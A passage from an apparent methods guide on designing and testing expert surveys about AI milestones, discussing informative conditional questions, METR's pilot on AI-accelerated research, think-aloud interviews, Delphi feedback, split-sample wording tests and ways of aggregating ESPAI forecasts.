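| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
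| AI completes a particular Turing test before 2030 | Forecasting sites | 0.27% |
| AI buys goods and services by itself on a large scale by 2030 | Interviews | 0.02% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving in 2030, the average interview question was nine times as informative as the average popular one (*p* = .025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, it was eleven times as informative, but the evidence for a real difference was weaker (*p* = .10).

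The comparison favours the interview questions in at least two ways. First, people on forecasting sites choose questions they find interesting, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the sites don't aim to find informative ones. Second, eleven of the 13 interview questions had passed a filter based partly on quick ratings from the same eight superforecasters, while the team chose the popular questions mainly by number of users. The filter had removed the other two interview questions, including the top scorer, but the team added them back. So "the average interview question" is the average of a shortlist, not of all 75. The question about AI buying goods, picked at random from the lower half of the list, scored below seven of the ten popular questions.

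With eight raters, a single answer can also change an average a lot. The voting and travel question averaged 3.55% mainly because one superforecaster scored it at 25%. Without that answer, its average would be about 0.5%, and the average for the seven interview questions resolving in 2030 would fall from about 1.2% to 0.8%. That is still well above the popular questions' average of about 0.1%.

But the ratings were unstable. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the one-minute and 20-minute scores was only 0.03. All the superforecasters who gave the revenue question a quick rating scored it at zero, but it came second among the 2030 questions when they took longer. The filter may therefore have removed some good questions. None of the differences between individual questions in the main survey were statistically significant, either. The study gives reasonable evidence that this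 set of questions is more informative than the popular set, but a team couldn't use eight such ratings to choose between two similar milestones.

The nine-fold difference also doesn't show how much the interviews contributed. The study has some separate evidence on this. A team member judged that 17 of 31 ideas about AI alignment (making AI do what people intend) were mostly or wholly missing from the forecasting sites. But *The promise of conditional forecasting* describes a small 2023 tournament in which people rated questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 as more informative, on average, than those written by other participants. A fairer test would compare interview questions with questions that a good writer or a current AI model produced with the same aim but without the interviews.

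### When experts and superforecasters disagree

All eight raters were atypical forecasters who had taken part in the institute's adversarial collaboration. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the concerned group in that collaboration put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 concerned experts, but each answered only some of the questions, so each question had four to six expert ratings.

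The experts' most informative question was whether the world will still have no aligned AGI by 2070. Its informativeness score was 14.7% of the maximum for the experts and 0.37% for the superforecasters. If the answer was yes, the experts' estimates of extinction risk rose by half on average, while the superforecasters' fell by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have pictured a world with no AGI, rather than one with only unaligned AGI. If so, a milestone team should split the question in two and ask again before reporting a disagreement about risk.

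The wording of a warning sign can even reverse its effect. On average, the experts nearly doubled their estimate of the risk of extinction if AI stopped people from doing things such as voting and travelling. A reader asked why, since such an event might also frighten governments into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that the number of experts was small and pointed to a similar question in the adversarial collaboration, where the warning signs were many deaths or extensive damage. The concerned group, which overlapped substantially with these experts, lowered its estimate in that case, mostly because it expected people to respond. An interviewer should therefore ask separately what an event would show about AI and what people would do about it.

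### Predicted and actual changes of mind

All of these scores depend on people's predictions of how they would react to events that haven't happened, and those predictions could be wrong. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, asked students how likely Bill Clinton was to have won or lost particular American states in 1992. Students with no other information gave an average of 51%. The average was only 53% among those asked to suppose that he had the same result in a second state, but 64% among those who saw on a website that he really did.

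Each group had only 20 students, and guessing at an old election is very different from spending 20 minutes on a forecast. In two other experiments, which used cards, students who supposed a fact was true gave almost the same average answer as students who learned it was true, although those who learned it were more accurate. Still, people may not know how much an event would change their minds, and a milestone that experts call uninformative could turn out to matter.

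A team can check this with a milestone that will resolve soon. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology, and 65 of them again afterwards. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with access to the models would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate of that risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

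The trial's result surprised most of the forecasters, yet nearly half didn't change their estimate of the risk. They had also seen each other's answers by then, so the trial may not explain all the changes. A milestone team could ask each expert in advance what they would believe after each possible result, and compare that with what they say afterwards.

When a milestone is decades away, the team can't wait for it to resolve. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes testing how well forecasters predict each other's judgements, including judgements about which questions are informative. This would show whether experts understand one another's views, but not whether they would change their minds in the way they say they would.

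### METR's pilot on the acceleration of AI research

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters whether AI would greatly speed up AI research. The experts had done technical AI research or had experience forecasting AI. The main question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

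The pilot measures progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. The participants gave a forecast for threefold acceleration, then gave new ones supposing that AI had reached various levels of research ability by 2027. The median forecasts included:

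| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| Threefold acceleration, if AI does better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The month-long projects greatly changed the superforecasters' median but hardly changed the experts', and the gap between the groups fell from 12 percentage points to 2.5. This suggests they disagreed mainly about whether AI would be able to do such projects in time, and much less about what would follow if it could.

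Participants were also asked to suppose that AI had exceeded human performance on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day. Both groups thought they would learn little from this, and many already expected it by 2027. An event that someone expects can't raise their forecast by much. If a superforecaster gives acceleration an 8% chance and success on RE-Bench a 90% chance, success can raise the acceleration forecast to at most 8.9% (8%/0.9), even if acceleration would be impossible without it.

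Some participants also doubted that RE-Bench measures the right abilities. One thought developers would train their models for the test, even if unintentionally. Another thought faster AI research depends on novelty and open-ended planning, which month-long projects require and RE-Bench largely doesn't. Because the projects are both longer and more open-ended than RE-Bench tasks, the pilot can't show how much of the difference is due to length.

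McCaslin and colleagues measure how well a milestone would bring people together by its *value of discrimination*, the expected fall in disagreement between two people once they learn whether the event has happened. It is negative if they expect to disagree more afterwards. To calculate it, a team also needs to know what both people would think if the event didn't happen. METR's medians show that success on month-long projects would bring the two groups closer, but they don't show what failure would do.

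The disagreement about consequences was much harder to resolve. In the pilot, both groups forecast the probability of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a rise in the risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split, so some of the gap may again exist because the two groups imagined the same event differently.

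METR treats the results as suggestive. Few people took part, the experts weren't representative of the field, and answers to several questions differed by factors of hundreds or more, which makes the medians fragile. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a later set of LEAP questions on the same subject.

### How to mix the two

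Questions about informative milestones take longer to answer. A respondent can date a milestone in a few minutes, but the conditional trees study asked its raters to spend about 20 minutes on each question. At that rate, five questions would take over an hour and a half, so the team can give each respondent two of the five at random. With 100 respondents, each question would still get about 40 answers.

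The right mixture depends on what the survey is for. The numbers below are a rough starting point:

| Purpose of the survey | Milestones in an agreed order | Milestones chosen for information |
|---|---|---|
| Track how fast AI is advancing | 8 | 2 |
| Find out why experts disagree | 3 | 5 |
| Warn people who have a decision to make | 4 | 4, all of which could happen before the decision |

Even a survey meant to study disagreement needs a few milestones whose order experts agree on, so that the team can tell whether two experts differ about the speed of progress or about something else. The team should calculate agreement on order and spacing only for these milestones, because low agreement on the others wouldn't be a flaw.

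The team should choose the informative milestones as a set. Two milestones that would change an expert's mind for the same reason are worth less together than the sum of their separate scores. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about all 16 possible combinations of results for four of their questions. On average, their estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its starting value if all four events happened and fall to 0.3 times if none did. Sixteen scenarios are too many for most surveys, but an interviewer can ask whether a second milestone would still matter once the first had happened. The answer will vary between experts, so the team should ask several.

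Some milestones are useful for both agreement and information, and the team should choose those first. One example is success on month-long research projects, which fits between week-long tasks and fully automated research and would also change what many forecasters expect to happen next.

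## Testing the questionnaire and deciding when to stop

The open-ended interviews help the team decide what to ask about. Once it has a draft questionnaire, it needs a different kind of interview to check whether people understand the questions as intended. In a *think-aloud interview*, also called a cognitive interview or a walkthrough, a tester fills in the draft survey while explaining how they understand each question and how they arrive at an answer.

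The interviewer also has to behave differently in a think-aloud interview. A surprising remark about AI, which would deserve a follow-up in an open-ended interview, is mostly a distraction here. The interviewer should also resist the urge to help. If a tester asks what "without help" means, the interviewer should ask what the tester would take it to mean, because real respondents will have nobody to ask.

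### A think-aloud interview, step by step

The steps below draw on Duke University's *Tipsheet* (2024) and on Cibelli Hibben and de Jong's *Cognitive Interviewing*, a University of Michigan guide. Suppose the team is testing the milestone "in a published test, AI completes a research project without help".

1. The interviewer asks permission to record and explains that the questions are on trial, not the tester.
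2. The tester reads the milestone aloud and keeps talking while deciding on a year. If they go quiet, the interviewer asks what is going through their mind.
3. Once the tester has given a year, the interviewer asks how they decided on it.
4. The tester says in their own words what the question is asking.
5. The interviewer asks prepared questions about words the team is unsure of, such as "What did you count as help?"
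6. The interviewer asks about any hesitation, in a way that blames the question. "What made this one hard to answer?" is better than "Why didn't you understand it?"
7. Afterwards, the team enters the results in a spreadsheet with a row for each question and a column for each tester, so that it can see at a glance which questions several people misread.

The tester might say that somebody will still have to restart the machines, answer 2029, and then restate the question as "When will a company announce that its AI did a project alone?" On a completed questionnaire, 2029 would look like any other answer, but the interviewer has learned that "help" is unclear and that this tester took a published test to mean a press release.

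Cibelli Hibben and de Jong divide answering into four stages: understanding the question, recalling relevant information, forming a judgement and giving a response. This tester went wrong at the first stage. Another might understand the milestone but have trouble at the last stage, because they believe AI has already reached it and the form has no option for that answer.

Thinking aloud makes a survey take two or three times as long, so a 20-minute questionnaire needs 40 to 60 minutes. Both guides set a limit of 90 minutes. If the survey is too long, the team can divide it between testers or test only the questions most likely to confuse people. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong recommend at least two rounds, with a week or more for each, and cite general guidance of 5 to 15 interviews per round. They also advise against doing more than three interviews a day. If the first few testers have trouble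 with the same word and the fix is obvious, Duke University advises making the change immediately, because more interviews about that word would teach the team nothing new.

Testers try harder than survey respondents do because an interviewer is listening. They read the resolution criteria to the end and rarely quit halfway. The tests can therefore show whether a careful reader understands the question, but not how many respondents will read it carefully.

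AI Impacts tested and refined the ESPAI questions this way. ESPAI takes about a quarter of an hour, so a think-aloud test of it would take 30 to 45 minutes. But most questions go to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. If ten testers were assigned questions in the same way, there would be a 60% chance that none of them saw a given question meant for 5% of respondents. A team that gives each respondent only some of the questions should therefore choose which ones each tester gets.

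The testing left some ambiguities. ESPAI asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", a deliberately broad phrase, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear how much of respondents' probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. Think-aloud interviews can show how individual testers interpret such a phrase, but a handful of testers is too few to estimate how common each interpretation is among several thousand respondents.

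### What ten walkthroughs caught and missed

The team that did the ten or so walkthroughs mentioned earlier has described its work on the questionnaire, which it used to survey AI safety and governance researchers about existential risk. The team asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and then to give probabilities for five scenarios and for "other". It invited 135 researchers, and 75 replied.

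In each walkthrough, a tester completed the survey on a call while commenting on it. This produced much more useful feedback than asking people to email their thoughts. It was also less work for the testers, who didn't have to write anything up or remember what had bothered them earlier in the survey. The team kept running walkthroughs until the design had begun to stabilise and the testers were basically happy.

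The testers reliably found flaws, but their suggested fixes often didn't help. Several times the team made a change that one tester wanted, and the next tester asked for the old version back. This happened with the question of whether to make the scenarios mutually exclusive, so that a catastrophe could fall under only one of them. The walkthroughs didn't resolve this, and several respondents to the finished survey objected that the scenarios overlapped.

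A survey specialist who replied to the team's account compared testers' complaints to judgments about grammar. People can often hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks. A team should treat a complaint as evidence of a problem and look for its own solution. If two testers ask for opposite changes, they may want the question to serve different purposes, in which case no wording will satisfy both.

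Other flaws went unnoticed because nobody complained. The survey defined an AI catastrophe as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. After publication, a reader pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a safe AGI would have prevented, had anyone built one. The team had meant to include such cases but agreed that the definition didn't make this clear. Two respondents could have read it differently and so answered different questions, and both their probabilities would have looked normal. Answers varied widely, and there is no way to tell how much of the variation comes from such differences in interpretation.

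The survey's author thought afterwards that the team should have seriously considered interviews instead. An interviewer can check that they and the respondent mean the same thing. They can also change a bad question and go back to the few people who have already answered it, whereas a survey that has gone out with a bad question loses all the answers to it. Interviewing is realistic for a small field. At three interviews a day, one person could talk to 75 researchers in five working weeks, but would need about four years to interview the 2,778 people who took the 2023 ESPAI.

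The author also suggested including more open questions in the survey. The specialist saw some value in this but warned that open questions take much more effort to answer than closed ones. Tired or annoyed respondents answer the closed questions less carefully, skip some, or leave, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. Marking the open questions as optional only partly solves the problem, because some people still write very long answers and then complain that the survey took longer than promised. The specialist recommended considering separate studies for open and closed questions.

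A team that has followed the interview cycle has already done the open study. It can still check for unnoticed misreadings by asking each respondent to describe, in one sentence, what they pictured for one milestone chosen at random. With 100 respondents and ten milestones, the question yields about ten descriptions of each milestone and takes each person a minute.

### Why agreement after feedback is different

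The Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing the group's, may appeal to a team that wants to show agreement. It brings answers closer together in some groups but not others, and even when it does, the questions may be no clearer than before.

For *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues used a Delphi study to decide what people who forecast AI should work on. They invited 32 experts, and 15 answered four open questions, such as which problems researchers should prioritise. Four facilitators merged duplicate answers, grouped the rest and put a summary in a shared document for anonymous discussion. They made the discussion optional so that people wouldn't drop out, and it drew two minor comments. Twelve of the 15 then rated the problems and methods from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

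This is close to the first half of the interview cycle, done in writing. It saved the experts' time, but nobody could ask them what they meant. The facilitators paraphrased the suggestions as briefly as possible and acknowledge that they lost nuances. Experts could leave ratings blank, and some methods received only two ratings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues couldn't tell whether experts left a rating blank because they had no opinion, had no time or didn't understand the item. A milestone survey can avoid this by offering "I don't understand the question" as an answer.

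The experts' ratings also varied widely on the importance of asking whether to measure AI progress by tasks or by abilities. Eight people rated it on a five-point scale, with an average of 3.2 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.5. They may have disagreed about its importance, or they may have understood "abilities" differently. Since they rated each item only once, the study also can't show whether feedback would have brought their ratings closer together.

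The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave feedback a much better chance to work. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, exchanged written arguments in teams and revised their answers. One question asked how likely it was that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent AI, would affirm by various dates that AGI exists. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports how the spread of forecasts changed during the tournament:

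| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Down 42% | Up 207% |
| Date of "advanced AI", defined by four tests | Down 38% | Up 35% |

The experts' spread rose by 207%, which means it tripled, but only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom. In a group that small, one person changing their mind can cause such a rise. If five experts answered 44%, 47%, 50%, 53% and 56%, and the last then moved to 80%, the standard deviation would triple. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also says that 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out of the tournament. If the spread at the end covers only those who stayed, departures could have changed it too.

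The superforecasters, who were more numerous, did move closer together, but they didn't move far towards the experts. At the end, their median probability that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050 was 20.5%, compared with 46% for the AI experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

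Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for comments and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime. They also never got to know their team of a dozen people, most of them identified only by anonymous usernames. Another participant wanted calls instead of comment threads. A better format might have changed more minds.

But even successful feedback wouldn't have served the purpose of the interview cycle. For example, when asked about "automating AI research", Ana answered 2030 and Ben answered 2042, but Ana was thinking of whole research projects and Ben of a company without human researchers.

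In a Delphi study, Ana and Ben would both see the median of 2036. Ana might move to 2033 and Ben to 2039. Their forecasts would then be half as far apart, but they would still be thinking of different events.

Suppose they had interpreted the phrase the other way round. Ana would have answered 2034 for the company without researchers, and Ben would have answered 2034 for whole projects. They would have seemed to agree, and a Delphi team would have seen no reason for another round. Clearer questions would have revealed gaps of four years for one event and eight for the other. A team therefore shouldn't judge its wording by whether the dates get closer together, because a good revision can move them further apart.

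Feedback also produces agreement only among the people who receive it. Everyone who takes the final survey sees its wording, but most were not on the panel and never saw the panel's median. To learn how experts respond to each other's dates, a team can run a Delphi round after the launch, keep everyone's first answers and report both sets. While still drafting, the team can safely show experts a list of other people's interpretations of a milestone, without dates.

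### When to stop testing

A run of testers without problems is weaker evidence than it seems. If a quarter of respondents would misread a question, three testers chosen at random would all read it correctly 42% of the time. Five would do so 24% of the time, and ten 6% of the time. Five is a reasonable compromise, since a misreading shared by half of respondents would get past five testers only 3% of the time. The team can use rules like these:

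| What happens | What to do |
|---|---|
| A tester pictures a different event, and would give a different date for the intended one | Reword the milestone and test it again |
| Testers ask for opposite changes | Choose a version, record why, and stop revising that point |
| Testers picture the same event but give very different dates | Leave the wording alone |
| Five new testers in a row picture every event as intended | Stop testing |
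| The launch date arrives and one milestone still confuses people | Remove that milestone and launch |

The team should set the launch date before the first interview. Otherwise they will always find one more objection to deal with, and every extra round takes time and effort.

**Testers.** The risk survey's team found that the best testers were the people it most wanted as respondents. Duke University advises that testers should not also take the survey, so choosing them from the invitation list reduces the number of responses. About 15% of those invited to ESPAI in 2023 completed it, so using ten invitees as testers would lose one or two responses. In the risk survey, where 56% replied, it would lose five or six out of about 75.

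The interviews use up many more people. Suppose a team interviews 24 people in the first round, adds six newcomers in each of two later rounds, sets aside 20 experts to check the wording, and recruits ten testers. It would need 66 people. If people agreed at the same rate as the researchers Field and colleagues approached, 25 out of 182, the team would have to invite about 480, more than most specialist fields contain. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that tired experts may refuse to take part in future studies, and suggest that people new to this work practise on PhD students.

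Duke University likewise accepts "close enough" testers. The team could run the first few sessions with PhD students or researchers from a neighbouring field, who will catch most of the obvious faults, and save the scarce experts for the nearly finished version. In a very small field, the team may have to let the expert testers take the survey too. It should then flag their answers, as with those of former interviewees.

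**Comparison with earlier surveys.** Duke advises leaving repeated questions unchanged because rewording breaks the comparison with earlier answers, so there is no need to test them. This is sensible if a question is only slightly unclear. But if half of the respondents misunderstand it, the series is tracking a mixture of two opinions, and the team would do better to start again with a new wording. It can ask both versions for one year to measure the effect of the change. Correcting an outdated fact is a smaller change, and AI Impacts has made several such edits to ESPAI's task descriptions.

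Milestones go out of date while the team is improving them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's estimate that time horizons, the lengths of tasks that models complete half the time, are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow by a factor of about 3.2 during six months of interviewing and about ten in a year.

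For example, a researcher suggested a 40-hour software task as a milestone in 2025. By November 2026, the longest horizon among public models was 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. If the trend continues, models will reach 40 hours about two months later. If a team put this milestone in its first draft in December 2026 and spent six months on interviews, models would probably reach it before the survey went out.

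The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the horizons would grow by a factor of between about 2.9 and 3.6 in six months. But if the human times are consistently too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, that would move the date when the horizon reaches 40 hours by about four months.

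The team can reduce the problem by testing a milestone whose number can be changed later. For "AI completes half of a set of programming tasks that each take a skilled person 40 hours", the team needs to test whether people understand what counts as a programming task and who counts as skilled. Once testers understand those parts, the team can replace 40 with 160 just before the launch and run one or two quick checks. A fourfold increase is two doublings, or about seven months of progress at the current rate. Distant milestones, such as robots building a data centre, are less likely to need replacing.

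Skipping the think-aloud tests would save very little time, because two one-week rounds take about an eighth of a doubling time. Recruiting experts and waiting until they are available takes much longer, so the team should book the testers while it is still drafting the questionnaire.

### Planning and rehearsing the analysis

Before the launch, the team should write down how it will analyse the answers and publish the plan, a step called *preregistration*. Anyone who looks through enough results will find a pattern, and a test chosen after seeing the pattern will usually confirm it. The risk survey's team didn't preregister. It expected to find something interesting by looking at the results, and went through two laborious rounds of analysis and writing. Reviewers found the conclusions from the first round flawed.

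For a milestone survey, the plan should say:

- which pairs of milestones count towards ordering agreement
- how to treat "never" and "already happened"
- whether to include answers from former interviewees and testers
- which groups to compare, and how large a difference between them would matter
- who can see individual answers and what the team will publish.

The last item is easy to overlook. The risk survey's team promised participants that only its three members would see the raw answers, and regretted this when it wanted help with the analysis. A team can still report analyses it didn't preregister, as long as it says that it chose them after the answers came in.

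The team should then test the plan on invented answers. The survey's author suggests completing the questionnaire about ten times while pretending to be different people, which also reveals missing answer options. The specialist suggests generating some data by computer that fit the team's hypotheses and some that don't.

Suppose the computer generates 60 respondents who agree on the spacing of four milestones, then has 20 of them misread milestone C as an easier event, which halves their waiting times for it. If there is no other variation, the spacing model's errors for C fall into two separate groups. Its predicted wait is half a doubling too long for those 20 respondents and a quarter of a doubling too short for the other 40.

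Real answers vary for many other reasons. If the computer adds random variation to every answer, with a standard deviation of one doubling, the groups overlap so much that the team can no longer tell who misread C. The team then knows, before inviting anyone, that it can't detect this mistake from the dates alone. It can add a question asking respondents which of two descriptions is closer to what they pictured for C, and try that question on the next tester.

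## Checking that the answers do not depend on wording or on who replied

Even after careful interviews, drafting and testing, the date a survey produces can depend mostly on how the question is worded. The usual check is a *split-sample test*, in which the team writes two versions of a question, gives each to a random half of the respondents, and compares the answers. Because the halves are chosen at random, they should hold similar views about AI. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is responsible.

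If two versions of a question get different medians, that doesn't show which version is better. Similar medians don't prove that either version is clear, because two questions that both used the phrase "automate AI research" would probably get similar medians even while Ana and Ben still pictured different events.

### Every task and every occupation

The best-known gap comes from ESPAI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that 1,714 people in the 2023 survey dated "high-level machine intelligence" and 774 dated "full automation of labor". The definitions were:

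- **High-level machine intelligence:** unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Full automation of labor:** for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both questions told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both also told them to think about feasibility, not adoption. These are the years by which the combined forecasts reached 50%:

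| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The gap looks incoherent because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in a surgeon's job, which seems to leave nothing for the surgeon to do. "Every task" would seem to include deciding what to do next and fitting the parts of the job together. All occupations should therefore become automatable no later than all tasks, and perhaps earlier, since some tasks belong to no occupation.

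Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questionnaires. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupation question, people had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated, so they had just been thinking about hard cases when they dated the automation of all occupations.

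An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), adds two possibilities from question testing. People may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". They may also take the automation of an occupation to mean that employers have replaced the workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

The forecasts for single jobs help a little in choosing between these explanations. The combined forecasts for surgeons and AI researchers also came later than the forecast for every task, so the word "all" can't be the only cause of the gap. Physical work can't be the whole explanation either, because AI research involves very little of it. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers. That also counts against the physical explanation,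 but only weakly, because the survey had just asked them about AI researchers.

A further split test could tell the explanations apart by changing one thing at a time. One group would get the occupation question without the preceding list of jobs, another would get it with the assumption about science added, and a third would get the question with a sentence saying that "tasks" includes physical work.

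### What interviews could have revealed

Think-aloud interviews apparently showed that people read "occupations" in unintended ways. An interviewer could also have shown one person both definitions and asked which would come first, which the survey couldn't do because each respondent dated only one. But someone who sees both definitions may notice their similarity and give matching dates, hiding the effect of the wording. Interviews are good for finding out why two wordings might get different answers, but a split test is needed to measure the size of the difference.

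The number of people matters too, because answers vary widely. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers from people whom ESPAI asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task or every occupation. The median answer was 20 years away for tasks and 70 years away for occupations. The middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years for tasks and from 20 to 200 years for occupations.

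With answers that varied, ten testers for each version would probably have been enough to notice a gap of 20 against 70 years. Most wording effects are smaller. If the logarithms of the waits follow a bell curve with about the same spread as ESPAI's, a team that wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level needs roughly these numbers:

| Effect of the wording | Respondents needed for each version |
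|---|---|
| Doubles the wait | 35 |
| Makes it 50% longer | 100 |
| Makes it 25% longer | 340 |

A survey with 100 respondents is therefore large enough for one split test, or two if they are crossed so that every respondent takes part in both. Survey designers should reserve these tests for the milestones that matter most.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

ESPAI crosses its tasks and occupations with a second split. It asks half of its respondents in how many years they would give a milestone a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. It asks the other half how likely the milestone is within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The task question uses 40 years instead of 50, a mistake from an earlier survey that the team has kept for consistency.)

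People give later forecasts when they are given a number of years and asked for a probability than when they are given a probability and asked for a year. In 2023, the median respondent who was asked for a year expected a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 20 years. The median respondent who was asked for a probability gave a 30% chance at 20 years and a 50% chance at 40 years. When Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the waits for a 50% chance were 17 years for those asked for a year and 34 years for those asked for a probability. They found an effect in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

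Nobody knows which form of the question gets more accurate answers, so ESPAI gives them equal weight. The answers may differ because respondents infer from a list of years what range the survey team considers plausible. A team could test this by asking some respondents about 5, 10 and 20 years and others about 10, 20 and 50.

The effect matters less for comparisons over time. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the form of the question can't explain the change because both surveys used the same mixture of forms. But if respondents give years in one survey and probabilities in another, a twofold difference between the surveys' waiting times might not reflect any difference between the respondents.

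The form can also change the spacing between milestones. Adamczewski's figures allow a rough comparison:

| | Every task | Every occupation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for a 10% chance, when asked for years | 5 years | 40 years | 8 |
| Wait at which the median answer is 10%, when asked for probabilities | 10 years | 50 years | 5 |

The ratios don't match between the two forms. If changing the form had doubled every wait, they would match, and the difference would count as a change of pace in the spacing model from the second round of interviews. Because they don't, a team that interviews with one form and surveys with the other may find that its spacing has changed only because the form did. It should use the same form in both.

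Small probabilities can be far more sensitive to wording. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute survey, people who gave a percentage put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at a median of 5%. Others, who saw examples of unlikely events such as a lightning strike and answered in the form "1 in X", gave a median of 1 in 15 million. Both the examples and the form of the answer differed, so it isn't clear which mattered. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she knows of only one such result and that the lower numbers may not be more reliable. Still, a team that asks about unlikely milestones should test both forms.

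Some wording changes make little difference. In the ESPAI question on how much society should prioritise AI safety research, half of the respondents saw an extra example about bias in AI, and their answers were almost the same as those of the other half.

### How the analysis changes the date

A respondent gives ESPAI three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. To combine the forecasts, the team fits a curve to each person's points, then takes the mean probability across the curves for each year. Adamczewski repeated the 2023 analysis using other ways to fit and combine the curves.

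The choice of curve made little difference. ESPAI uses the gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable numbers and so can't usually pass through three points. Some fits were bad, such as one that turned a respondent's 90% chance within 150 years into 99.98%. But most were acceptable, and when Adamczewski used curves that match all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed.

Averaging mattered much more. Suppose three experts give these chances that a milestone will have arrived:

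| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 1% | 5% | 90% | 32% | 5% |
| By 2080 | 10% | 85% | 100% | 65% | 85% |

The median probability is lower than the mean for early dates and higher for later ones, so it makes the group look more certain about when the milestone will arrive. Adamczewski found this pattern in ESPAI's answers on human-level AI and on single jobs. When asked about the automation of every occupation by 2080 or 2100, many respondents gave probabilities close to 0% and many others close to 100%. Neither the median nor the mean describes such a group well.

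Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be worse. ESPAI records "never" as 100 million years, so the mean wait for a 50% chance of automating every occupation is 784,000 years.

Adamczewski also merged the answers about tasks and occupations. His table compares the result with ESPAI's method:

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, ESPAI's method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
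| Every occupation, ESPAI's method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, using medians | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun gives 2110 for occupations, compared with the published 2116.) The merged range of dates is the narrowest of the three, although merging two groups that disagree should widen it. Taking medians narrowed the range, and the experts still disagree as much as before.

Adamczewski merges the two dates because readers otherwise choose the one they like. Of the 20 articles he looked at that cite the survey, six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. Selective citation is a real problem, but the merged date, 2073, doesn't answer either question, and Adamczewski is only moderately confident that merging is an improvement. A milestone survey is partly meant to find out whether people are dating the same event, so its team should keep the two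 results separate and always report them in the same sentence.

His advice about showing disagreement is easier to accept. The narrow band around the combined forecast in ESPAI's charts shows how precisely the survey measured the average, but some readers may mistake it for the range of opinion. Adamczewski would instead show the middle half of respondents, whose probabilities for 2048 on the merged question run from 1% to 60%.

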